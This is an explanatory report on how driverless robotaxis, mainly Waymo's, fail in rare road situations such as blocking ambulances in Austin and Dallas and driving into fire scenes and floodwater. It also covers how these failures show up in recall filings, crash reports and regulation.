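# How deployed robotaxis fail in unusual road situations

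## How does a robotaxi decide what to do, and how do its failures become known?

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human at the wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it an automated driving system (ADS). Waymo runs the largest fleet in the United States. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), its roughly 3,000 cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. Zoox and Tesla run smaller services in the United States, and Baidu Apollo Go and Pony.ai operate in China. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

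Robotaxis have blocked ambulances, driven into fire scenes and floodwater, started moving against a police officer's signal, entered coned-off lanes, driven in circles and stopped in large numbers at once. Each of these situations is rare, but there are so many kinds of rare situation that a large fleet keeps encountering them. Engineers call this the long tail. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo because it has a large fleet and files public recall reports, so the number of Waymo cases doesn't show that its cars do worse than other companies' cars.

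The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, distinguishes driver-assistance systems from automated driving systems (ADS) by who must watch the road. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed but needs a human who stays fully engaged throughout. An ADS aims to do the whole driving task within set conditions. The cases in this report come from cars in service with no driver, where nobody on board is responsible for correcting a mistake.

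### A fire engine across the street

Suppose a robotaxi with a passenger turns into a street where a fire engine with flashing lights is stopped at an angle across most of the road. Hoses run across the road to a hydrant, and firefighters are walking between the engine and a house. The gap to the left of the engine is wide enough for a car.

A robotaxi's software plans its route on a stored map. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, describes detailed maps that include the type of roadway, bus lanes and rail crossings. When a fire has just blocked a street, such a map still shows the street as open because nobody has had time to mark the fire on it. Once one of its cars meets an unplanned closure, Waymo can route the rest of the fleet away, and some public safety agencies notify the company of areas to avoid. The first car to reach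 a new fire may get no warning from either source.

The fire doesn't put the street out of bounds either. An operator lets its ADS drive only within a scope of operation (engineers call it the operational design domain), which is limited to certain roads, times and weather. In California, Waymo's scope includes all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, as well as rain and fog, but excludes widespread snow or ice. Waymo can narrow this scope at any time, but it must first know of a reason to do so.

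From here on, the ADS relies on its sensors and, for the most part, on learned models, which are software that engineers train on examples instead of writing out as rules. Waymo's blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the sequence. A network called the sensor fusion encoder turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a set of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent account that draws on an interview with Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov, adds some detail. The software matches each lidar measurement to the corresponding pixels in the camera image, which fixes the object's position in three dimensions. Each object probably then gets a list of numbers in a format that the network has learned. Some numbers might separate a fire truck from a tree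 trunk, and others might record where a pedestrian's arms and legs are. The newsletter's author inferred this step from a 2024 Waymo research paper, and Waymo gave him few details.

The encoder also combines readings over time. A single image can't show whether the fire engine is moving, but a series of images shows that it is standing still while the firefighters walk. This matters because Waymo designed its cars to respond differently in the two cases. They are meant to yield to moving emergency vehicles, whichever way those are heading, and to detect a stationary emergency scene from far enough away to steer away from it, with a multi-point turn if necessary.

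The ADS now has a list of objects with their positions and speeds, but the list doesn't show that the street is closed. A second learned network, which runs alongside the encoder, has to infer that. It is a vision-language model, a type of network that handles images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and then tuned on driving data. In Waymo's example, which is similar to the fire-engine scene, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, the lanes beside it are physically clear, and the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The car needs the same signal in the fire-engine scene, where the gap on the left is drivable but the hoses mean that nobody should drive through it. Waymo said the model can do this but gave no figure for how often it does. Understanding AI explained that Waymo does not rely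 on such a model alone because it can be slow to respond, locates objects imprecisely, and may miss objects or report ones that are not there.

Both networks feed a third, the world decoder. It predicts what other road users will do (a firefighter may step into the gap, the car in front may start to reverse), draws an up-to-date map of the scene and generates paths for the robotaxi. It also has to balance competing goals, such as when the passenger wants to arrive and the drivers behind want to move, but the street is closed. Waymo trains the model to drive safely, comfortably and legally, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. This suggests that the model's ranking of goals comes at least partly from training, and that engineers can't simply look it up in a list.

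The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. A separate layer on board then checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's post does not list the checks, which matters because a check for collisions alone would approve a path through the gap to the left of the fire engine, where there is nothing to hit.

### Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition

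When a car is stuck or a scene is ambiguous, the ADS can ask remote assistance staff for help. They answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering the car themselves. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can give only information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described much the same arrangement for its robotaxis, in which a request goes to any available qualified agent, an answer arrives within seconds, and the ADS keeps driving in the meantime and may reject the advice.

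On the fire-engine street, an agent looking through the car's cameras would probably recognise the closure at once and suggest turning round. But the ADS has to send a request first, and the agent has to answer in time. Waymo told the senator that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Waymo offered this as evidence of how little the cars depend on people, which is fair, but it also means that a person may never advise on a scene that the software has confidently misread.

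The word "usually" in the definition covers differences between companies. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of its February letter, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla allows direct input by a remote operator, but only from a standstill and within limits on speed and acceleration, according to its letter in the same set of replies. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported in March that practices varied, with large differences in operators' qualifications and response times.

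About 70 Waymo agents are on duty for the whole fleet at any moment, or one for every 40-odd cars. That works as long as few cars need help at once. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argued that the combination of robotaxi and assistant needs to be acceptably safe, whether or not the assistant counts as a driver. He is right, and explanations of failures should also cover both. A bad suggestion from an agent can cause the same failure as a bad inference by the onboard software, so a full account of an incident needs the record of the car's request and the agent's answer.

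If neither the ADS nor an agent finds a way forward, the car falls back on a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state an ADS should reach when it cannot continue its trip. California's regulations define it as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters when the driving system fails (or, in cars with a driver, when the driver does not respond to a request to take over). Waymo also applies the term when conditions are outside the car's operating limits. When choosing where to stop, the ADS takes into account open kerb space, nearby road users, parking law and the likely effect on traffic.

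If a street full of fire equipment has no open kerb, the car stops where it is, perhaps where the second engine needs to pass. Its passenger and the people around it are safe, but California's definition does not cover the people waiting for the engine.

### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

Suppose the robotaxi drives over the hoses or stops in the second engine's way. There are four possible explanations, and they differ mostly in what the car's log would contain. The log records what the ADS detected, predicted and chose.

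| Explanation | What it means | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception gap | The ADS does not detect, or wrongly identifies, something that matters. | The log contains no hoses, or has the fire engine down as an ordinary lorry. |
| Missing common sense | The ADS detects the objects but does not infer what the scene means. | The log lists engine, hoses and firefighters correctly, and the ADS still treats the street as open. |
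| Priority error | The ADS recognises what matters but ranks another goal above it. | The log marks the street as closed, and the car enters anyway to get out of the way of traffic behind it. In a simulated replay without that traffic, it stays out. |
| Policy caution | The ADS stops or waits because its designers chose that response to uncertainty. | The stop follows from a rule or threshold that the designers set, and it recurs whenever the same trigger does. |

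Policy caution differs from the other kinds of failure because the software is doing what its designers intended, so an engineer searching the log for a malfunction would find none. That doesn't mean the designers made a good choice.

How easily anyone can apply these tests depends on how the developer built the system. Waymo kept separate modules, so its engineers can check from the sensor fusion encoder's output whether it found everything it should have, as Understanding AI pointed out. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's older modular design was much easier to debug, but that Tesla gave it up because writing human values into code proved so difficult. Tesla moved to a single network that runs from camera image to steering command, which makes it harder to say where detecting ended and inferring began. Waymo's design also leaves some of this unclear. A diagram of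 the model in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, includes text "rationales" alongside the objects. If Waymo logs them, they may show how the ADS interpreted a scene, though a rationale that a network generates need not be the reason the car acted as it did.

Waymo's recall filings give some idea of how the tests work on real events. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. The word "detecting" is evidence against a perception gap. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off while its red lights were still flashing. It added that it had designed the automated driving system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This looks like a priority error, because the cars correctly stopped for the bus and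 then apparently left to avoid holding it up.

One event can also have several causes. In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the ADS wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause is a priority error. The second could be a perception gap, if the ADS never detected the cones, or missing common sense, if it detected them all but did not infer that the lane was closed. The remedies would differ, because better detection would do little for a system that already detects the cones.

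### The records, and what each one leaves out

The companies hold the logs. Everyone else has to work from records that someone made for another purpose.

Recall reports come closest to explaining causes. In a software recall, a developer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and remedies it with new software or limits on operation, usually without taking cars off the road. Part 573 of the federal vehicle-safety regulations governs the report, which has fields for the developer to describe the defect, its cause, the chronology and the remedy. In the freeway report, the cause field is empty, so readers have to rely on an ambiguous "and/or" in the description of the defect. The chronology is more useful. It shows that a Waymo safety committee reviewed events from 11 April onwards and that the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, eight weeks later.

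A filed remedy doesn't prove that the developer found the whole cause. According to the NHTSA freeway report, every affected car had new software by 29 June. But according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November over further entries into construction zones, and Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. The larger gap in these reports is that they cover only safety defects, so a car that holds up a fire engine for several minutes without touching anything may never appear in one.

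Most blockages are also missing from NHTSA's crash data, because companies have to report only crashes. Under the Standing General Order, which dates from 2021, they must report a crash if an automated driving system (ADS) was in use within 30 seconds of it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or property damage passed a threshold introduced by a 2025 amendment. The most severe crashes must be reported within five days and the rest monthly. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative and whether the car was within its scope of operation at the time, the two fields that would help most in finding the cause. They need not report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these data alone. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps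 in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the order's survival but objected that the amended version dropped some earlier requirements and did little about companies that underreport.

Federal investigators can learn more because they can question the company, and they can open an inquiry without a crash. In October 2025, NHTSA opened one after a single media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that because Waymo's cars were covering some two million miles a week, other such incidents had very likely happened already. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, looks at far fewer cases. Both agencies are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car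 struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. What investigators learn depends on which incidents they hear about and what the company gives them, and their findings can take a long time to appear.

Local records contain much of what federal records miss. A fire crew that waits behind a stopped robotaxi can note the delay in its incident log, and a police officer can write up a car that ignored a signal. In the school bus case, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 documented incidents in Austin. The city's school district reported them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Without a local count, the federal file might have been much thinner. But each department logs what it needs for its own work, in its own format, and a busy crew may log nothing. Two cities' totals can differ because the cars behaved differently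 or because only one fire chief asked for reports.

California has a newer kind of record, the notice of noncompliance, which police issue to the company because a robotaxi has no driver to ticket. An officer can issue one only after witnessing or learning of a traffic violation. A robotaxi that freezes out of caution at the edge of a fire scene may not get a notice, because it may not have broken any traffic law.

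Bystanders' videos are often the first sign of a new kind of failure. People film striking events, so the videos don't show how often failures happen, and many begin after the car has stopped. They also show only the outside of the car, which can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, described a Waymo car that tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which a California Highway Patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan attributed this to a lack of common sense. He may well be right, since a person who has never seen such a roadblock still knows not to overtake the police car. But the car would have looked the same from outside if its ADS had failed to detect the flashing lights, or had recognised the roadblock but prioritised getting away from a swerving vehicle over staying behind it.

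## Why do robotaxis block fire engines, ambulances and police?

Early on 1 March 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street in front of an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting with its lights flashing. The public record is unusually full because city officials later testified about that night and Waymo gave statements to several news outlets, but it doesn't include the car's log.

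### Austin, 1 March 2026

The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. from the area around Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street. The Austin Chronicle reconstructed what followed from testimony to two city council committees in April. About eight minutes into the response, an empty Waymo car that someone nearby had hailed stopped in the middle of Nueces Street. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that the car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn" as it neared the pickup spot, then "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared partway through the turn.

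Waymo gave CBS News a slightly different account for *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo said the car began its U-turn to clear the way. If so, the car was already getting out of the ambulance's way when it stopped to yield.

The ambulance driver took another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) timed the police response from the video. An officer arrived about 30 seconds in and used his phone to scan a QR code on the side of the car, the method given in Waymo's guide for emergency crews to reach its specialists. He took roughly another 30 seconds to get into the car, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

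Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the car blocked the street for about a minute. These figures partly measure different things, since the officer's two minutes start when he arrives, while the ambulance crew's delay starts when they meet the car and includes the detour.

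Robert Luckritz, chief of the local ambulance service, said the blockage had no effect on patients as far as his service could tell. More than 20 of its units responded, and the first crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. But that outcome depended on other ambulances being closer and a second street being open.

A longer blockage followed a few streets away. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets, but four or five Waymo cars were lined up at the corner of Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the committees that police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars left only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

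These cars probably shouldn't have been there. Austin expects robotaxi companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency with a digital boundary called a geofence. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, testified that Waymo's geofence was "significantly smaller". City staff also said that Waymo did not set it up quickly. Waymo might not have had enough warning to keep the first car away, but that hardly explains the group of cars that arrived after the first blockage. Part of the failure therefore lay with Waymo's operations staff and procedures, not the onboard software.

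### Dallas, 28 May 2026

In May a natural gas explosion wrecked an apartment complex in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas and killed three people. Jonathan Banda, a county deputy constable, was one of the first two officers to respond, and according to FOX 4's *Dallas apartment explosion*, a Waymo car initially blocked his way. Local television broadcast his body camera video in June, and KERA News verified it for *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

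The empty car was sideways in the street. Banda told it several times to go forward, then reached inside and grabbed the steering wheel. When the car connected him to a Waymo assistant, he explained that there was a fire around the corner. The assistant asked him to wait, and more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to be having an issue. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. Waymo then unlocked the car remotely, Audacy reported, and Banda drove it aside. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

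Waymo disputed that its car had obstructed anyone. In a statement that FOX 10 Phoenix printed in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, the company said the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and had paused for passing traffic when Banda approached. It said "the street remained clear and other vehicles passed by unimpeded" while he dealt with the car and the assistant. Banda remembered hearing sirens and seeing another fire engine coming down the street with hoses the crews needed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine.

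Waymo's account also raises the possibility that Banda may have kept the car there by trying to hurry it along, since an ADS shouldn't finish a three-point turn while someone is leaning through the window. Waymo did not claim this, and only the log could confirm it. But police officers will naturally walk up to an empty car in the road, and developers have to plan for that.

The Austin officer knew the procedure and was driving the car away within about two minutes. In March, Dallas officials had told The Texas Tribune that they were still working out how their crews should deal with driverless cars. These two cases suggest that training made the difference, but they are too few to prove it.

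### Other cases, and San Francisco's earlier reports

On 14 September 2026, an Austin Fire Department engine tried to pull into a hotel driveway with its emergency lights on and met an empty Waymo car. A hotel guest filmed what AutoSpies described as a slow-motion standoff. The car may have been yielding to the engine while the engine waited for it to clear the driveway, the same problem as on Nueces Street, but the video isn't enough to establish that.

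The technology news site TechCrunch counted at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which police or other crews had to take control of Waymo cars, according to Live in the Future. The Dallas explosion came later and would add one more. The true number of blockages is certainly higher, because the count leaves out cars that moved off after remote help, as at Sixth and Guadalupe, and any that fire crews steered around and did not report to the press.

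Fire crews in San Francisco described much the same problem three years earlier, when Cruise and Waymo were both operating there. By August 2023 the city's fire department had tracked 55 episodes in six months, five of them in a single week, according to an NPR report on radio station KUNC's website (2023). In one of them, a Waymo car inched towards a water line that firefighters had just filled. Police put the car in park and waited for Waymo to collect it. The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* listed others, including a fire engine that had to back up and find another route to a blaze, and two blocked firehouse driveways. The 55 episodes also include cars that drove into emergency scenes, so they are not a count of blockages.

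"It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said at a public meeting that month. In their slides for the meeting, *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) asked California's regulators how, and how quickly, a driverless car that blocks an emergency crew should be cleared. California's rules with time limits took effect almost three years later.

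### How a pause becomes a blockage

If Waymo's statements are accurate, the cars on Nueces Street and in Oak Cliff had both stopped mid-turn, which largely explains why a brief pause became a blockage.

Suppose police cars have closed the road ahead of a robotaxi. It begins a multi-point turn to leave, as Waymo intends, and for several seconds it is at right angles to the traffic. If an ambulance approaches during those seconds, the robotaxi yields by holding still and blocks the street. Yielding this way makes room only when a car can first pull over from a normal lane. The car on Nueces Street was a Jaguar I-PACE, which is longer than a traffic lane is wide, so it blocks more than one lane when it stops sideways.

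The software's task then gets harder as the ambulance pulls up close, other drivers squeeze past, and people walk over and shout. This takes up room the car needs to finish its turn and makes everyone nearby harder to predict. A human driver might reverse until the bumpers almost touched, put two wheels on the kerb, or wave at the ambulance driver to back up a little. An ADS that keeps a set distance from people and treats the kerb as the edge of the road may not find any path that passes its checks. The Austin video fits this explanation, since the car creeps forward without clearing the street. By then the car was blocking the ambulance and may have been waiting for it to move.

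Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that this is where machine learning is at its worst. The Austin video fits that description. But muddling through often means departing from normal driving practice in small ways, and a developer might reasonably hesitate to let a car do that on its own.

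Waymo's remote assistance agents can normally only advise the car. If that fails, a person has to contact Waymo, prove their identity, wait for the doors to unlock, then get in and switch off the ADS. The identity check prevents people from taking a robotaxi by pretending to be police officers, but in Dallas it further delayed the response to a fire.

Waymo says emergency crews asked for the ability to move its cars. In a statement to the news site SFGATE, quoted by Futurism, the company added that it does "not seek to make it the default" and would rather the car left the lane by itself when it can. This is a sensible aim, and for some vehicles there may be no alternative. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel. Tesla also designed its Cybercab without one, so an officer couldn't get in and drive it out of the way. Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs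 as severe weather approaches* that Austin's emergency crews recently trained to handle the Cybercab.

### Why stopping is the default

Telling robotaxis to keep moving instead of standing still can also be dangerous, because a car may move off after misreading its situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then misread the situation and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

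In its recall report to NHTSA that November, which covered 950 cars, Cruise said its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The remedy was new software that keeps the car still in such cases. Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the automated driving system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The error was in perception, and the software's response would have been reasonable if the classification had been right.

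Fire crews want a stopped robotaxi to get out of the lane. But if an ADS may be wrong about what is beside or underneath the car, moving can injure someone, while staying put usually only delays people. This is a good argument for stopping by default, but it can't be the original reason for the default, because San Francisco's firefighters had been complaining about stationary cars for months before the crash.

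The argument is also much stronger in some situations than in others. Right after a collision, someone may be under the car, so it should stay still until a person has checked. On Nueces Street, nobody reported that the car had hit anyone, and the people at risk from a delay were shooting victims a few streets away. A default that treats both situations alike doesn't account for the harm a stopped car can cause by delaying emergency responders.

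### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented several cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to things like flares, smoke and traffic cones.

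Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a danger that arises when nothing has broken. The international standard ISO 21448 distinguishes two forms. A system may perform too poorly for its task, as when it fails to recognise a flare, or its designers may have specified the wrong behaviour, as when a car correctly follows an instruction to hold still where it blocks an ambulance. Morrison wrote of an inability to "detect and appropriately respond", which covers both, so we can't tell from his letter which cause NHTSA thinks is more common. A developer can't rebut a claim of functional insufficiency by showing that the software worked as intended, because the intended behaviour may be what causes the danger.

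He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". One car may go a long time without meeting an ambulance in the middle of a U-turn, but ambulances and fire engines are on the streets of a large city every day. Developers can plan for emergency vehicles needing to get past, even though the details of each scene may be new.

NHTSA's letter named no company or incident, according to *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). Nobody outside the agency can therefore check the pattern against its evidence. The letter also specified no penalty, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026). Morrison told developers that the agency would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. Meetings leave less of a public record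 than recall filings do. Waymo did not immediately comment on the letter.

A note by the law firm Holland & Knight, republished by Mondaq (2026), describes a package of measures that NHTSA announced on 30 July. Most of them would help companies put more driverless cars on the road. Zoox, for example, got permission to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The package also included work on a national performance standard and the first update of federal guidance since 2017. The agency invited comments on remote assistance and on how cars should interact with emergency crews.

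A bill from Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, would go further. It would require every operator to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds. Authorities could declare an area off limits for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews, with civil penalties for companies that break the rules.

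Incidents continued after the letter, including the standoff at the Austin hotel two months later. In November, California Highway Patrol officers had to use their cars to keep a Waymo behind a rolling roadblock, Police1 reported in *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

### California's time limits

California already had time limits like those in Mullin's bill. The Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Centrum.cz) summarised the state's rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026. A company must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds. If authorities order it to keep its cars out of a geofenced area, it must remove them within two minutes. If a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance, the company has 72 hours to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 hours if someone could have been hurt. The department can then restrict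 the company's operations or suspend its permit.

California's rules have no force in Texas, but a two-minute order to clear the area might have emptied the corner of Sixth and Guadalupe, where crews spent several minutes waving at cars that didn't move. It would probably have helped Banda less, because a car stuck across a street can't leave on command. A prompt answer doesn't guarantee a prompt solution either. The assistant was already on the line when he asked Banda to wait, and the car then stood there for more than 30 seconds. A limit on how long a car may block an emergency vehicle would come closer to what San Francisco's fire department wanted in 2023, but it would be harder to enforce because someone would have to decide when the blocking began.

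Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. Since the end of May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers, and they must supply a plan for how emergency crews should deal with their cars.

### The likeliest explanation

Policy caution best explains the blockages on Nueces Street in Austin and in Oak Cliff in Dallas. Waymo says the Austin car detected the ambulance and yielded to it, so a perception gap is unlikely. The Dallas car also stopped partway through a turn to let others pass. Similar stops under similar conditions suggest a designed response. The main evidence against this explanation is the Dallas assistant's remark that the system seemed to have an issue. That could mean a fault, or it could just be what staff say when a car won't move.

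Caution explains why the cars stopped, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stayed. A person who saw an ambulance waiting a few metres away would realise that their own car was blocking it. Neither car behaved as if its ADS had worked this out, so a lack of common sense probably also contributed. A priority error is harder to rule out. Axios described the Austin car as stuck between two things it was trying to do, and the ADS may have registered that the car was in the way but ranked yielding above finishing the turn. Waymo gave city and state officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event, which might show whether this happened, but the public can't read it. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe failed in a different way, by not responding to people who were directing them.

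Waymo responds that its cars handle emergency vehicles smoothly at all hours in dense cities, and that it learns from the exceptions. It declined to attend the April council meeting, saying it had already answered officials' questions in private. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution defended robotaxis' overall record, telling The Texas Tribune that their fatality rate is already much lower than that of human drivers. But Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports argued in Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) that a system which can't cope with lights and sirens should come off the road until the company proves it can.

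Tomer's point doesn't answer the complaint, because it is about deaths in crashes, and crash figures don't include delayed ambulances. Waymo's most concrete change, expanding the "Avoid the Area" zone it sets up after an emergency alert, does answer part of the complaint. A wider zone would have helped at Sixth and Guadalupe, and might have helped on Nueces Street if Waymo had drawn it within the first eight minutes. But a car that is already sideways in front of an ambulance needs to be able to finish its turn.

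## Why do robotaxis drive into fire scenes and flood water?

The cars in Austin and Dallas stood still when emergency crews needed them to move. Other Waymo cars have driven into a fire scene, a police standoff, lit fireworks and floodwater when they should have stopped. After the floods, Waymo filed a recall report that partly describes what the software did. For the other cases, the public evidence is mostly videos and witness accounts.

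### A fire, two police scenes and fireworks

One night in late December 2025, firefighters blocked part of Melrose Avenue in Hollywood, Los Angeles. According to KABC's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025), a Waymo car drove past the road flares and into the closed area, apparently with a passenger in the back. Witnesses said the car stayed for about ten minutes, then made a U-turn and drove away.

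A Waymo car should turn round before it enters a fire scene. The ADS may have missed the flares or mistaken them for litter, since flares are small and lie on the road. That would be a perception gap. Or it may have identified the flares correctly but not inferred that the road was closed, which would be missing common sense. KABC reported no explanation from Waymo. The ten minutes are just as hard to interpret, because the car could have been waiting for remote assistance or for a fire engine to move.

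Waymo did explain a similar case from a month earlier. At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, a Waymo car drove its passenger through a scene in downtown Los Angeles where police were making an arrest after chasing a stolen vehicle. In KABC's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025), a company spokesperson said the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles and turned into an open area where other vehicles were also driving. If that is right, the ADS detected the blockage and went round it, much as it would go round a broken-down lorry. A person might have wondered why the police were there and kept well away. This looks like a lack of common sense, although the other drivers nearby seem to have made the same choice.

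The evidence from Atlanta is weaker. According to *Waymo Robotaxi Stalls in Police Standoff After Recall of 2,000 Vehicles*, an item on an investor news site, a car carrying a passenger drove past several marked police vehicles on 17 February 2026 and stopped in the middle of a crime scene. An officer manually disengaged the ADS, and Waymo's roadside staff collected the car. Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six-Page Playbook For Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026), produced with help from AI, places the event on Cheshire Bridge Road and reports that the city's police adopted written instructions in 2025 for handling robotaxis that stall or enter closed scenes.

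Marked police cars are much easier to detect than flares, so a perception failure is less likely in Atlanta than in Hollywood. One parked police car doesn't mean a street is closed, so the ADS has to infer a closure from how several are parked and what the officers around them are doing. It probably failed at that step, but without a statement from Waymo or the car's log, this is only an educated guess.

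On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks. Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of them, told a local television station that a man was setting off a firework in the middle of the road as her car pulled up to a four-way stop, and that the car then started driving. Boston 25 News reported her account and Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt and the car was undamaged. She said the car didn't appear to slow down or react, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). Fox News' *Waymo drives through exploding firework in San Francisco* notes that in video of the incident, someone in the street seems to wave at the car to stop. Maxwell's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that the other car, which was empty, caught fire after driving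 over a firework near Connecticut Street.

An unlit firework is about the size of a drinks can. City streets have many small objects that a car can safely drive over, and a robotaxi that stopped for all of them would often block traffic. So the ADS may have detected the firework and classed it as harmless. A human driver would have noticed the man bending over it, the sparks and the people standing back, and would have waited. Waymo said it was reviewing the incident with the passenger, but no cause has been published.

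### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

The flood cases are better documented. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into Salado Creek. Pope and Salazar (2026) reported in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that it was not recovered until days later.

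Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the event. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, the whole fleet at the time. It describes a defect that occurs only on faster roads, where a vehicle slows for a flooded lane but doesn't stop. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, but the affected systems date back to March 2022, so it wasn't blaming a recent update.

About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). Government Technology reported that cars with passengers had also got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September that led Waymo to pause service there for three days. The recall chronology begins on 20 April and omits these events. They may have involved slower roads or a different fault, but they show that Waymo knew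 its cars could end up in floodwater.

### Why detecting the water isn't enough

Shallow and deep water look much the same in camera images, and lidar and radar don't reliably show the road underneath. In principle, an ADS could estimate the depth if its map records the road's height precisely and it can detect where the water's edge meets the road. It could then calculate how far the road dips below that level. But the estimate will be wrong if the water is flowing downhill or has washed away part of the road. Muddy water can also hide a strong current.

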